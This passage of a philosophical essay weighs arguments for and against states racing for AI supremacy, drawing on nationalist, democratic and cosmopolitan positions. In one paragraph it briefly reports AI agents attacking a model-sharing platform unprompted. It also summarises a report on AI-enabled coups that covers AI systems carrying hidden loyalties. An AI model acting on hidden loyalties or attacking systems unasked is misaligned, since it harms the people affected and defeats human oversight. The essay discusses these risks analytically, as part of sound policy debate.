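These cases are weaker evidence about morality than about law. Goodin uses international law only as a rough guide to settled moral beliefs, and some of the rules may simply reflect what states could get each other to accept. The rule about foreign ships also has an exception for extreme emergencies, which a nationalist will want to claim for AI. Still, the cases make it hard to treat partiality as a general permission to shift burdens abroad. McMahan calls the view that nothing limits what a nation may do to others for its own benefit "implausibly extreme".

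### The reply from self-defence

A nationalist can accept Pogge's limit and reply that it allows self-defence. We may injure an attacker to save ourselves, and a state may kill invading soldiers. Pogge's father, who may not steal medicine, may still fight off a man who is trying to kill his daughter. If a rival is trying to gain the power to subjugate everyone else, then stopping it is also defence, even if it harms the rival.

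This is a serious reply as far as the rival is concerned, but a race also endangers countries that attack nobody. The nationalist has to argue that defenders are permitted to endanger bystanders too. War offers some support for this, since nearly every war kills civilians, yet few people conclude that an invaded country must surrender.

Lazar's *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* gives the nationalist the most support. He argues that our duties to protect our loved ones from the severe harms of war can override the right to life of some of the people soldiers must kill to win. If he is right, special duties can sometimes outweigh duties not to harm, and Pogge's limit has exceptions.

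McMahan's *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”* grants that warfare inevitably kills people who have done nothing to forfeit their right to life, which is the problem Lazar wants to solve. According to Lazar's *A Reply to McMahan*, McMahan's central objection is that Lazar does not explain how a duty to loved ones could override the duty not to kill such people intentionally. Lazar answers that soldiers in ordinary wars intentionally kill many combatants who have not forfeited that right, so if such wars are ever justified, some of this killing must be justified as a lesser evil.

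Even if Lazar is right, his argument has limited application to AI. The duties he describes are owed to loved ones rather than to compatriots as such, and he denies that they permit intentionally killing noncombatants. A state racing to build advanced AI would presumably not intend to kill anyone, so the better comparison is with soldiers who foresee that an attack will kill civilians but do not intend those deaths. *Harming Civilians and the Associative Duties of Soldiers* discusses the idea that soldiers' duties to each other and to their compatriots could outweigh their duties to foreign civilians in such cases.

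But the law of war requires soldiers to take some steps to reduce the civilian harm they foresee, and many philosophers think soldiers must accept some extra danger to do so. By analogy, a state developing AI in self-defence would have to accept some delay to make its systems safer for everyone else. A state that takes this duty seriously is no longer racing, because it has stopped giving up safety for speed.

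### Catastrophic risk as a limit on strategy

Pogge asks what a state may do to outsiders. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, which RAND published in July, Cibralic (2026) asks how a leader should combine duties to citizens with duties to everyone. She borrows Nagel's distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. We can state an agent-neutral reason in general form without mentioning the person who has it. For example, suffering is bad, which gives everyone a reason to reduce it. The general form of an agent-relative reason has to mention that person, as with a duty that comes from someone's role, relationships or commitments. Nagel thinks that both kinds make legitimate demands on us and that no practical reasoning will remove the tension between them.

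Cibralic argues that national leaders face this tension over AI. They have agent-relative obligations to protect their own citizens. But transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape economies, military power and political order worldwide, also creates agent-neutral obligations to prevent grave harm to people of any nationality.

In her view, leaders must first rule out strategies that carry too great a risk of irreversible catastrophe, and may weigh these obligations against each other only when choosing among the strategies that remain. Suppose a president could race at full speed, develop AI more slowly with strict testing, or negotiate a joint limit with China. If racing carries too great a risk of killing everyone, the president must discard it before asking what is best for Americans. The president may then prefer slower development to a treaty because it serves Americans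 better, even if the treaty would be somewhat better for the world.

The order of these steps could change what governments do. *Infinite Potential* describes a RAND exercise on a scenario in which the United States and China both pursue AGI. Participants who gave threats to humanity less weight than the threat of falling behind China were motivated to recommend action against China's progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) is closer to Cibralic's order. It recommends that the United States put avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race.

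Cibralic's proposal is attractive partly because the limit also protects a country's own citizens, who would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else. But it is hard to decide how much risk is too much. Every strategy carries some risk, even stopping while a reckless rival continues, so a limit of zero would forbid them all. Permanent subjugation is arguably catastrophic and irreversible too, so a nationalist could say that the limit rules out losing. If every available strategy risks either global catastrophe or subjugation, a leader still has to compare the dangers. On Cibralic's view, the leader would presumably have to make that comparison for everyone at risk before giving her own citizens any extra weight.

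### How much more a citizen would have to count

A nationalist who rejects a prior limit on catastrophic risk has to say how much more a citizen counts than a foreigner. The probabilities in the following example are invented.

In a hypothetical case, a country has 340 million citizens, and 7.9 billion people live elsewhere. Racing for supremacy raises the chance that everyone dies by 1 percentage point and lowers the chance that a rival subjugates the country's citizens by 5 points. We count subjugation as half as bad as death. For the citizens, the extra danger amounts to 3.4 million expected deaths (1 percent of 340 million). The protection spares an expected 17 million of them from subjugation (5 percent of 340 million), which is equivalent to preventing 8.5 million deaths. The net benefit to the citizens is therefore equivalent to preventing 5.1 million deaths.

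The other 7.9 billion people get only the extra danger, which adds 79 million expected deaths among them. For the race's benefits to outweigh its harms, a citizen must count at least 79 ÷ 5.1, or about 15.5, times as much as an outsider.

Governments may well favour citizens by more than this when they spend money on health care. But Pogge objects that a weight suitable for giving aid doesn't apply to causing harm. A father may spend a hundred times as much on his daughter as on a stranger's child, but that doesn't mean he may endanger fifteen other children to make her safer.

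The answer also depends heavily on the assumptions. If racing adds 2 points to the chance that everyone dies instead of 1, the citizens' net gain falls to 1.7 million while the others lose 158 million, and a citizen must count about 93 times as much as a non-citizen for racing to be justified. At 2.5 points the citizens gain nothing, and above that they are worse off too, so no degree of partiality towards them could justify racing.

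The most important assumption is that outsiders gain nothing from the country's victory. If victory instead lowered their risk of subjugation by the same 5 points, that protection would be worth 197.5 million death-equivalents to them, leaving a net gain of about 118.5 million after subtracting the 79 million expected deaths. The race would then have a net benefit even if citizens counted no more than anyone else. Outsiders would break even if victory lowered their risk by 2 points. But they would get none of this benefit if the winner subjugated them itself, so this version of the argument depends on which country wins and how it would treat everyone else.

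## The case that democratic values justify dominance

Defenders of democratic dominance expect a democracy to protect other peoples where a dictatorship would subjugate them, so they think a race could be worth its risks even for people in other countries. Because their argument depends on how the winner is governed, they can support the United States pursuing dominance without accepting that China may do the same, unlike realists and nationalists.

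### Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's arguments

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would overwhelm any military that lacked it, even one with nuclear weapons. He most fears what a dictator would do with it. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, but robotic forces would always obey, and AI could test every citizen for loyalty. A dictator would then have no coup or uprising to fear, and the regime might never end. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States and its allies to build superintelligence first, with a large enough lead to allow time for safety work.

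He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know the right values, and a free society leaves room for people who disagree. He also concedes that superintelligence would tempt anyone who held it to crush opposition, and hopes that America's constitutional tradition would prevent this.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a similar plan the same year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his aim of "robust military superiority". The coalition would then share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off joining than competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, with democracies keeping their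 advantage.

In his 2026 essays, Amodei pays more attention to what democracies might do wrong. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he doubts that our political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the essay absolutely rules out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda but supports using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

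By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for this because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He proposes first placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then getting companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

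Amodei's view of China changed much less. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would put China in a position to "militarily dominate democracies". He infers that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so if American companies were a year ahead, they could lose a year. He had already told ChinaTalk, an interview series on China and technology, that if the two countries were level, neither would have much reason to stop. He is somewhat more relaxed in his follow-up essay in November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now says the United States has other ways to restrain China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

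Amodei has changed his mind about speed and about the purpose of a lead. In 2024 he saw a lead mainly as a route to lasting superiority, and now he also sees it as a way to gain time for safety. He still thinks democracies must stay ahead and deny chips to their rivals. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

If a Chinese lead of that size would let China dominate democracies, an American lead of the same size should let America dominate China, even though such a lead may sound much more modest than supremacy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Either leads in AI are less decisive than this comparison implies, which makes a Chinese lead less frightening, or Amodei is arguing for something close to a decisive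 advantage. Bauschard makes the related point that a lead in models isn't automatically a lead in factories, energy or drones, so anyone who predicts domination has to say which gap would produce it.

Both writers have a financial interest in being believed. Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI. Amodei's company sells AI to the US government, including through a $200 million Pentagon contract mentioned in The Decoder, and the chip controls he supports hold back its Chinese competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow it. None of this refutes them, and Amodei's warnings about his own product could also drive customers away. But it is a reason to want independent evidence for claims that rest largely on their judgment, such as how soon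 superintelligence will arrive.

The case for democratic dominance has three versions, which need different evidence. One is that dominance by a democracy is the lesser evil, another is that a democracy would hold power for everyone's benefit, and the third is that a democracy is entitled to spread its own institutions. Aschenbrenner and Amodei draw on more than one of these.

### A democracy as the lesser evil

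This version of the argument assumes that some state will dominate the world and concludes that it should be a democracy. The assumption is disputed, but if it is right, the argument is strong. A democracy can replace its leaders without violence, its courts sometimes rule against them, and its newspapers can report their mistakes. A dictatorship with AI might remove all of these checks permanently. Amodei's division of the world into democracies and autocracies, which the American magazine Current Affairs calls childlike, can be crude and still reflect an important difference.

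These checks mostly protect a democracy's own citizens, but the argument is about everyone else. Athens was a democracy when it destroyed Melos, and its citizens voted for the empire. Britain had a free press and an elected House of Commons while it ruled India. France gave all its men the vote in 1848 and kept ruling Algeria until 1962. Democratic institutions did help colonised peoples somewhat, because their leaders could appeal to public opinion in London or Paris in ways that would have been useless in Stalin's Moscow. History therefore supports preferring a democratic hegemon, but less strongly than a comparison of life in Washington with life in Beijing would suggest.

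A lesser evil is also worth accepting only while it prevents a greater one. A democracy, like the realist's state, would therefore need to show that deterrence was not enough, and to give up its supremacy once the danger had passed. Amodei's hope for an eternal 1991 goes well beyond this, because someone who takes power only to prevent something worse has no reason to want it to last forever.

### A democracy as a trustee

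In a more hopeful version of the argument, a democracy would use its power for everyone's benefit. Aschenbrenner wants the winner to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes a coalition whose members would share chips, defend one another with AI and bring its benefits to developing countries, while each nation kept full authority over its own affairs. Membership would start with democracies and gradually open to any country that met the coalition's standards.

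In law, a trustee manages property for someone else, and a court can enforce the terms and remove a trustee who breaks them. A supreme state would have appointed itself, and no court could remove it. After the First World War, the League of Nations handed former German and Ottoman territories to the victors as "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa received what is now Namibia on these terms and extended apartheid to it. The United Nations General Assembly ended the arrangement in 1966, but South Africa stayed until 1990. It left under military, diplomatic and economic pressure, which a state with a decisive advantage would not have to fear.

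This argument conflicts with the nationalist one, which many supporters of American supremacy also accept. A government that owes its own citizens much more than it owes foreigners is a poor trustee for foreigners. Elections make this worse, because a president who gave Indonesians an equal share of the benefits from American AI would have to defend the decision to American voters, and no Indonesian could vote for him.

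The US government has already shown that it can quickly disregard foreigners' interests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, citing national security concerns it did not define. The department may have had a good reason, and governments often restrict dangerous technology. But the order also covered citizens of allied democracies, who had no say in it.

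Rivals also do not see a leading United States as a trustee. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but a trustee would have to govern many of its beneficiaries by force if they saw it as a conqueror.

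### Spreading free institutions

The missionary version is the stronger claim that a democracy with enough power is justified in using it to make other countries democratic. Aschenbrenner's proposed guarantee of noninterference conflicts with this claim. Amodei is closer to the missionary view when he writes about degrading autocracies from the inside, although his coalition would mostly work through incentives, making membership increasingly attractive and staying outside less so.

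The liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill rejected the use of force for this purpose in his 1859 essay *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*. He wrote that an aggressive war for an idea is "as criminal as to go to war for territory or revenue". His main reason was that people who receive their freedom from a foreign army will probably lose it again, because they haven't acquired the habits and commitment that come from winning it themselves. He made an exception where a foreign power props up a tyranny, as Russia did when it helped Austria crush the Hungarian revolution in 1849. In such cases, he thought another state may intervene to restore the balance, so that the people can settle the matter themselves.

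Advanced AI gives the missionary a good reply to Mill, who assumed that a people determined to be free had some chance of winning. If Aschenbrenner is right about robotic armies, that chance could disappear, and the oppressed would then never free themselves without outside help. This may well justify helping them, for example with secure communications or defences against surveillance. It is a much weaker justification for world supremacy, because a people freed by a supreme state could not refuse its later demands.

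Mill's essay also shows the danger of making exceptions to the rule against intervention. He thought the rule did not protect peoples he called barbarous, and he defended British rule in India on that basis. He had spent 35 years at the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858. Amodei cites the company as an example of a business that became dangerously like a state. Mill's principle was sound, but he let the stronger party decide whom it covered, and a supreme AI power would be able to make the same decision.

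In his 1999 book *The Law of Peoples*, the philosopher John Rawls asked how liberal peoples should treat non-liberal societies. He described a "decent" society that does not give its members equal votes and may favour one religion, but is not aggressive, respects basic human rights and consults all its members through groups that represent them. Rawls argued that liberal peoples must accept such societies as equals, and should not even offer them incentives to become more liberal. He thought a decent people should be free to reform itself in its own way, and that treating it as inferior would cause contempt and bitterness. He did not extend this toleration to aggressive states that violate human rights, and he thought others may intervene in grave cases.

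Other liberals, such as Kok-Chor Tan, object that Rawls protects societies at the expense of dissenters inside them. A people's right to reform slowly does little for a woman in that society who wants an equal vote. This is a serious objection to Rawls's view of decent societies, but it isn't enough to justify the missionary's position. Even if China's government fails Rawls's test and so loses its claim to toleration, a decisive advantage over China would also be an advantage over Ghana, Jordan and Japan, whatever they had done.

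### Whether legitimacy at home gives authority abroad

The trustee and missionary versions assume that a democracy's legitimacy extends abroad. But an election authorises a government to rule only the people who take part in it. About 4 percent of the world's population lives in the United States. If American voters chose a government to run the world, they would deny the other 96 percent a say in who governs them, which is what democrats object to when a small elite rules at home.

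Goodin's 2007 article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* asks who should have a vote. A group cannot settle this democratically, because it would first need to know who may vote. Goodin argues that everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say. He includes everyone who might be affected, not only those who are, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, so nobody could list those people in advance. Since a state can put almost anything on its agenda, almost everyone in the world would get a vote on almost everything.

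Many people take this result as a reason to reject the principle. Robert Nozick had earlier imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice affects them all deeply, but none gets a vote on it. People have rights to decide some matters alone, and perhaps nations do too. Goodin accepts that a worldwide electorate may not be achievable, and considers instead limiting what a state may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

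Nozick's example supports a state's right to choose its own school curriculum much better than it supports a state's claim to power over everyone else. The woman may decide whom she marries because it is her life, but that gives her no authority to decide whom the rejected suitors marry. By the same reasoning, a nation's right to run its own affairs is a reason against another nation's supremacy.

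In a 2008 article on border control, Arash Abizadeh argued that democratic legitimacy requires a state to justify its coercion to all the people it coerces and to give them a part in deciding on it. This standard avoids the problem of counting everyone who feels some effect. Because border guards coerce foreigners as well as citizens, he concluded that a state has no right to settle its border policy alone. David Miller replied that keeping someone out of one country is not coercion, because it closes one option and leaves the person free to choose among many others, whereas coercion forces someone to do a particular thing.

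Even if Miller is right about borders, his reply would not apply to a state that used AI supremacy to shut down other countries' AI programmes or change their governments, because that state would be dictating what those countries did. Someone can therefore reject Abizadeh's conclusion about immigration and still accept that a supreme state would need the consent of the people it coerced.

A defender of democratic dominance can answer that this standard is too high, because no world electorate exists, China's leaders have even less authority over Brazilians than America's do, and somebody still has to act. This is a fair reply, but it defends dominance only as the lesser evil. An emergency may excuse taking control without people's consent, but it does not confer a democratic mandate.

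These objections hold even if the winner means well. A kind and competent American government would still lack the consent of the people it ruled abroad, and it could not promise that its successor would be kind. Voters' power to change course every four years is a virtue of democracy at home, but it would make the treatment of people abroad depend on American elections in which they could not vote. A well-meaning winner could answer much of this by giving other countries real control over its AI, but it would then no longer be supreme. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, asks whether countries outside the US–China contest will have any say over the rules at all. Amodei's coalition might give them a say, though he does not explain how it would make decisions or whether other members could overrule the United States.

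### Whether the winner would stay democratic

Which winner would be the lesser evil depends much more on how it would behave, and so on whether it would still be a democracy after winning. Katzke and Futerman argue that it probably would not. The racers assume that superintelligence would defeat the army of a great power. If so, Katzke and Futerman reason, whoever controlled it could also overpower the winning state's own courts, Congress and voters. In their view, racing makes this more likely because it rewards speed and secrecy, which leave the public little influence over what is built or who controls it.

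Overwhelming military power does not automatically lead to a coup. The US military could already defeat any domestic opponent, and it has never overthrown the government. But a coup would need the cooperation of the many people its power depends on. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow sent tanks to take control of the city, and the attempt collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not attack the Russian parliament. AI could do the work of soldiers, and coup leaders would then no longer need their cooperation.

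Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. They describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy:

- A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into its systems, which would then spread through the government and army.
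- A few people could have sole use of the most capable AI and rely on it for strategy, weapons design or cyberattacks.

The report recommends that developers make AI systems refuse to assist coups, test them for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the best models. These steps are easier to take before the systems are in place than afterwards. But they require slowing down to check each system and letting more people know about it, which a country in a close race will be reluctant to do.

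Amodei shares much of this worry. He warns that a drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would refuse, and he wants courts or a legal panel to be able to switch such weapons off. He would also ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use. But he notes that Congress can take several years to act, and he expects AI on the scale of "a country of geniuses" within a year or two if current trends continue. If he is right about both, the safeguards may well come too late.

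The democratic case for racing can fail if racing makes a country less likely to stay democratic, even if it also makes the country more likely to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country that develops AI slowly and openly has a 50 percent chance of gaining supremacy and, if it does, a 90 percent chance of staying democratic. Its chance of winning and staying democratic is then 45 percent. If racing raises its chance of supremacy to 60 percent but lowers its chance of staying democratic to 70 percent, the combined chance falls to 42 percent.

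The health of American democracy before any such victory matters too. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, measures democracy in nearly every country. Its 2026 report, which covers 2025, moved the United States from "liberal democracy" to the lower category of "electoral democracy". By V-Dem's definitions, an electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections but falls short on liberal requirements such as the rule of law and effective limits on the executive by courts and the legislature. Aschenbrenner hopes those limits would restrain whoever holds superintelligence.

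V-Dem relies heavily on expert judgment. Several specialists rate each aspect of a country's politics, and a statistical model adjusts for differences in how strict and reliable they are. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that experts may have become gloomier while democracy has changed little. More objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. V-Dem's researchers replied that such measures miss the subtler ways in which elected leaders weaken their opponents. Little and Meng's criticism concerns a worldwide trend, so it does not show that V-Dem is wrong about the United States in 2025, but it is a reason not to rely on a single index.

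Even a critic who thinks V-Dem judges the United States too harshly should hesitate to assume that American supremacy would be democratic supremacy. If the United States achieved supremacy in 2030, it would belong to whoever controlled the government and its AI systems that year, and nobody pursuing it in 2026 knows who that will be.

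## The cosmopolitan case against supremacy for any state

Many nationalists, and most defenders of democratic dominance, share the cosmopolitan belief that all people have equal moral worth, so that belief alone does not determine whether a state may seek supremacy in AI. An emperor could care equally about all his subjects while still holding power over them. A cosmopolitan needs a further premise to conclude that no state may hold such power. Immanuel Kant based his on freedom and Charles Beitz on fairness, while Nick Bostrom's principle for superintelligence concerns who should benefit from it.

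### Kant on universal monarchy

Kant's 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace* argues directly against one state ruling the world. Kant agreed with Hobbes that states without a common authority are in a condition of war, and he thought every ruler would like to end it by ruling everyone. Yet he preferred many separate states, despite their quarrels, to a single power that outgrows the rest and becomes a "universal monarchy". He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so world rule would turn into a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

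Advanced AI weakens part of this argument. An eighteenth-century emperor had to rely on distant governors he could not watch. A government whose AI could monitor and police every district might not have that problem, so its despotism might never collapse.

Kant's other objections apply even to a well-run empire. He wrote that a state, unlike the land it occupies, is a society of people whom nobody else may command, so no state may acquire another by inheritance, purchase or gift. He condemned European traders and colonists for treating the inhabitants of the places they reached as nothing. Instead of empire, he proposed a voluntary federation of free republics. If a powerful and enlightened people became a republic, he thought, others could choose to gather around it. This resembles Amodei's coalition of democracies, but Kant's federation would exist only to keep each member free and would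 give its founder no power over anyone.

### Choosing rules without knowing one's country

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that fair rules for a society are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or religion. Beitz extended the veil to hide nationality too in his 1979 book. He argued that nobody deserves to be born above an oil field any more than they deserve a talent, and that trade already binds countries into one system that benefits some and burdens others. Beitz was mainly arguing for redistributing wealth, but his point about luck also applies to being born in the country with the most AI chips.

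Rawls rejected this extension. In *The Law of Peoples*, representatives of peoples, rather than individuals, choose the rules for international relations. But the first principle he expected them to choose is that peoples are free and independent, and that others must respect their freedom and independence. Rawls and Beitz therefore disagree much less about supremacy than about how much rich countries owe poor ones.

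Suppose that someone behind the veil is equally likely to be anyone alive. She has roughly a 4 percent chance of being American, a 17 percent chance of being Chinese and a 79 percent chance of being neither. She has to choose between a rule that forbids every state to seek supremacy and a rule that lets states race for it. The following scores are invented, and run from 0 for death to 100 for the best life possible:

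- If states obey the ban, everyone's life scores 60.
- If they race, the United States and China are equally likely to win.
- A kind winner raises everyone's life to 90.
- A harsh winner gives its own citizens 90 and everyone else 10.

Her chance of belonging to the winning country is 10.5 percent, the average of 4 and 17. A harsh victory is therefore worth 18.4 to her on average (10.5 percent of 90 plus 89.5 percent of 10). The economist John Harsanyi thought that someone in this position should maximise her average prospects. If she does, she will accept the race if the chance of a kind winner is above about 58 percent.

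A more cautious person would need better odds. One way to model caution is to take the square root of each score, which makes a fall from 20 to 10 matter more than a fall from 90 to 80. She then needs a 69 percent chance that the winner will be kind. Rawls went further and thought the parties should choose the rule whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome is 10 with the race and 60 with the ban, so by his rule she refuses to race unless the winner is certain to be kind. If the race also carries a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the Harsanyi chooser needs a 67 percent chance that the eventual winner will be kind, and the square-root chooser needs 84 percent.

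The chooser's odds of being a citizen of the winning state matter less than one might expect. If only the United States could win, the Harsanyi chooser would need a 61 percent chance that it would be kind. If only China could win, the chooser would need a 55 percent chance, because a harsh China would have fewer foreigners to mistreat. Defenders of democratic dominance can reply that a democracy is more likely to be kind by far more than six percentage points. That may be true, and it would let them argue from behind the veil too, but they would then have to justify American supremacy almost entirely by what it would do for the 96 percent of people who are not American.

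Rawls thought it made sense to focus on the worst outcome when people cannot estimate the probabilities, when they care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and when the alternatives include outcomes they could not accept. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely a supreme state is to keep treating people well for a century, and permanent subjection is very hard to accept. But the safe option guarantees little to someone who is extremely poor or dying of a disease that AI might cure, so such people have a lot to gain beyond it. The veil of ignorance therefore gives a strong reason to refuse a race, but it doesn't prove that everyone behind it would refuse.

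### Bostrom's common good principle

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that superintelligence "should be developed only for the benefit of all of humanity" and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". He called this the common good principle, and it leaves room for private profit. For example, a company could promise to share with everyone whatever it earned above a trillion dollars a year.

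Bostrom wanted people to commit to the principle early. In a discussion of it by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, one contributor explained the advantage of settling the rules "before we know who the winners and losers are". Uncertainty about who will win works like a real veil of ignorance, but little of it remains in 2026. Brazilians can be nearly certain that Brazil will not be the first to build superintelligence. Americans and Chinese still face some uncertainty, and each might prefer a guaranteed share to the risk of getting nothing.

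The principle does not settle who may control superintelligence, so a supreme state that paid every human being a dividend could claim to comply. The Asilomar principles, which a conference of AI researchers drew up in 2017, added the words "rather than one state or organization", but this too is about who benefits. The Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018) includes a comment that AI should be "beneficial and empowering to all of humanity". This is a stronger standard, because payments from abroad can benefit a people without giving it any power.

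### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The most prominent recent statement of the cosmopolitan position is *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026. Leo describes a clash between "opposing imperialisms", in which some powers want to keep their supremacy and others want to take it from them. He names no country, but President Trump had described a race with adversaries "for supremacy" in a December 2025 order (America, 2026).

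Leo calls for "disarming" AI, by which he means freeing it from a competition for geopolitical or commercial dominance, not rejecting the technology. He also calls any plan to subjugate a nation "gravely immoral", with no exception for good intentions. His idea of the common good explains why. The common good belongs to everyone and people can achieve it only together, so adding up individual benefits does not measure it. A race that raised average welfare by sacrificing some peoples would not serve the common good, although a Harsanyi chooser might accept it.

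Some of this rests on religious premises. Leo derives human dignity from creation in the image of God. He also argues that because God gave the earth to the whole human family, property rights are subordinate to everyone's need for its goods, which he says now include algorithms, patents and data. A secular reader has no reason to accept these premises. But Leo also holds that reason can discover values that apply to everyone, and several of his claims need no theology, such as that subjugating a nation is wrong and that building a powerful machine gives nobody a right to govern. He offers a secular argument for sharing, too, when he points out that many people contribute to producing data.

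Leo's critics mostly attacked his proposal as impractical. Atkinson (2026), in *The Pope's AI Encyclical Marks the Triumph of Social Capitalism Over Neoliberalism*, compares disarming AI to the West disarming in front of the Soviet Union, and says China would never go along with it. But Leo asks for a shared international framework with "verifiable guarantees", and keeps a right of self-defence, which Love takes to cover Ukraine's defence against Russia. Atkinson's objection would be decisive if Leo had asked one side to disarm alone. Soviet leaders sometimes agreed to shared, verifiable terms, as in the 1987 treaty with the United States that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other. Still, Leo says little about what a country should do if its rival refuses, and Atkinson is right that this is the hard case.

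Atkinson also accuses Leo of wanting to abolish intellectual property, which would leave companies with little reason to invest in new drugs and software. The worry about investment is reasonable, but Leo asks for "adequate forms of sharing and access", which licensing or a tax on large profits could provide.

Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) praises Leo for criticising the race for dominance but faults him for never discussing AGI or the catastrophic risks that many scientists expect from it. This omission weakens his case against supremacy, because he leaves out the possibility that the winner destroys everyone by accident and the claim that AI could make one state's power permanent. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, was polite but noncommittal about the encyclical. He told NBC News that moral principles never change but "the way you apply those principles does", which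 would let him accept every principle in the encyclical while still pursuing AI dominance.

### If one state's victory were best for everyone

A harder objection to the cosmopolitan case starts from its own premise that everyone counts equally. If one state's victory would be best for everyone, then impartial concern favours that victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge this, but believe that their prudential arguments against racing also defeat the moral case for it.

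Their reply only partly succeeds. The danger of a catastrophe matters for humanity as well as for Americans, because everyone would suffer from it. But a race that is bad for Americans overall could in principle be good for humanity, if most of the benefits went to people elsewhere. If a race brought AI medicine two years earlier, and that medicine prevented a fifth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the race would save 24 million lives. Most of those lives would be outside the winning country, but an impartial observer has to count them all.

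However, this argument for speed holds only if racing adds very little risk. Twenty-four million people are about 0.3 percent of the world's population. If racing adds more than 0.3 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, it kills more people in expectation than it saves, even if we ignore future generations. Someone who wants to race for humanity's sake would have to be extremely confident that hurrying is safe.

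Cosmopolitans who judge actions by their consequences oppose supremacy because they expect it to go badly, so better evidence about alignment or the likely winner could change their minds. Some would welcome a benevolent hegemon if they could be sure of getting one.

Cosmopolitans who start from rights, as Kant did, object in principle to any state's supremacy. A comment on *Pope Leo's first AI encyclical* points out that invading a poor and corrupt country to give its people modern medicine might well reduce suffering, yet the Church does not endorse such invasions. On this view, people have a right to govern themselves that better health care does not override. (Whether a kind ruler still wrongs those it rules is a large, separate question.) One difficulty is that a rival may violate the same rights on a larger scale if nobody stops it. These cosmopolitans can answer that a state may defend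 other peoples against a would-be conqueror, but may not conquer them first to keep them safe.

The two groups would disagree about whether to accept a trustworthy winner, but no government in 2026 can show that it would be one. Until one can, both groups have reason to oppose the race for supremacy.

### Who could act on the cosmopolitan view

Critics often object that cosmopolitans address their demands to nobody. Humanity as a whole has no government, army or chip factories, and the states that have them answer to their own citizens. ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* (2026) suggests that non-Catholics listened to the Pope partly because he has no AI to sell. However, he has no way to stop others from building it.

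This charge is much stronger against some cosmopolitan demands than others. Sharing control of AI requires institutions that hardly exist, but each state can refrain from subjugating other countries on its own, just as a person can refrain from theft in a town without police. States can also cooperate without a world government. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, while other countries continued theirs, and then used treaties and its navy to press them to stop. The example is awkward because Britain could do this only by dominating the seas, but it did not need to rule the other slave-trading countries to make a difference.

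The other objection is that restraint rewards whoever cheats. If the United States holds back and China secretly does not, the world still gets a supreme state, the one that broke its promise. Suppose the Harsanyi chooser behind the veil sees a 20 percent chance that someone breaks the ban, wins and rules harshly. The ban is then worth about 52 to her instead of 60. She would prefer an open race to this unenforced ban if the chance of a kind winner was above 46 percent. The threshold would be 58 percent if everyone kept the ban.

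But a cosmopolitan does not have to support an unenforced ban. The principle that no state may have supremacy also gives states a reason to stop others from getting it. A country can keep up in AI, protect its nuclear deterrent and demand inspections while rejecting supremacy for itself, as long as it stops short of making everyone else defenceless. It is hard to say exactly where that line falls, because some defences threaten other states' deterrents.

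### What the state in front owes

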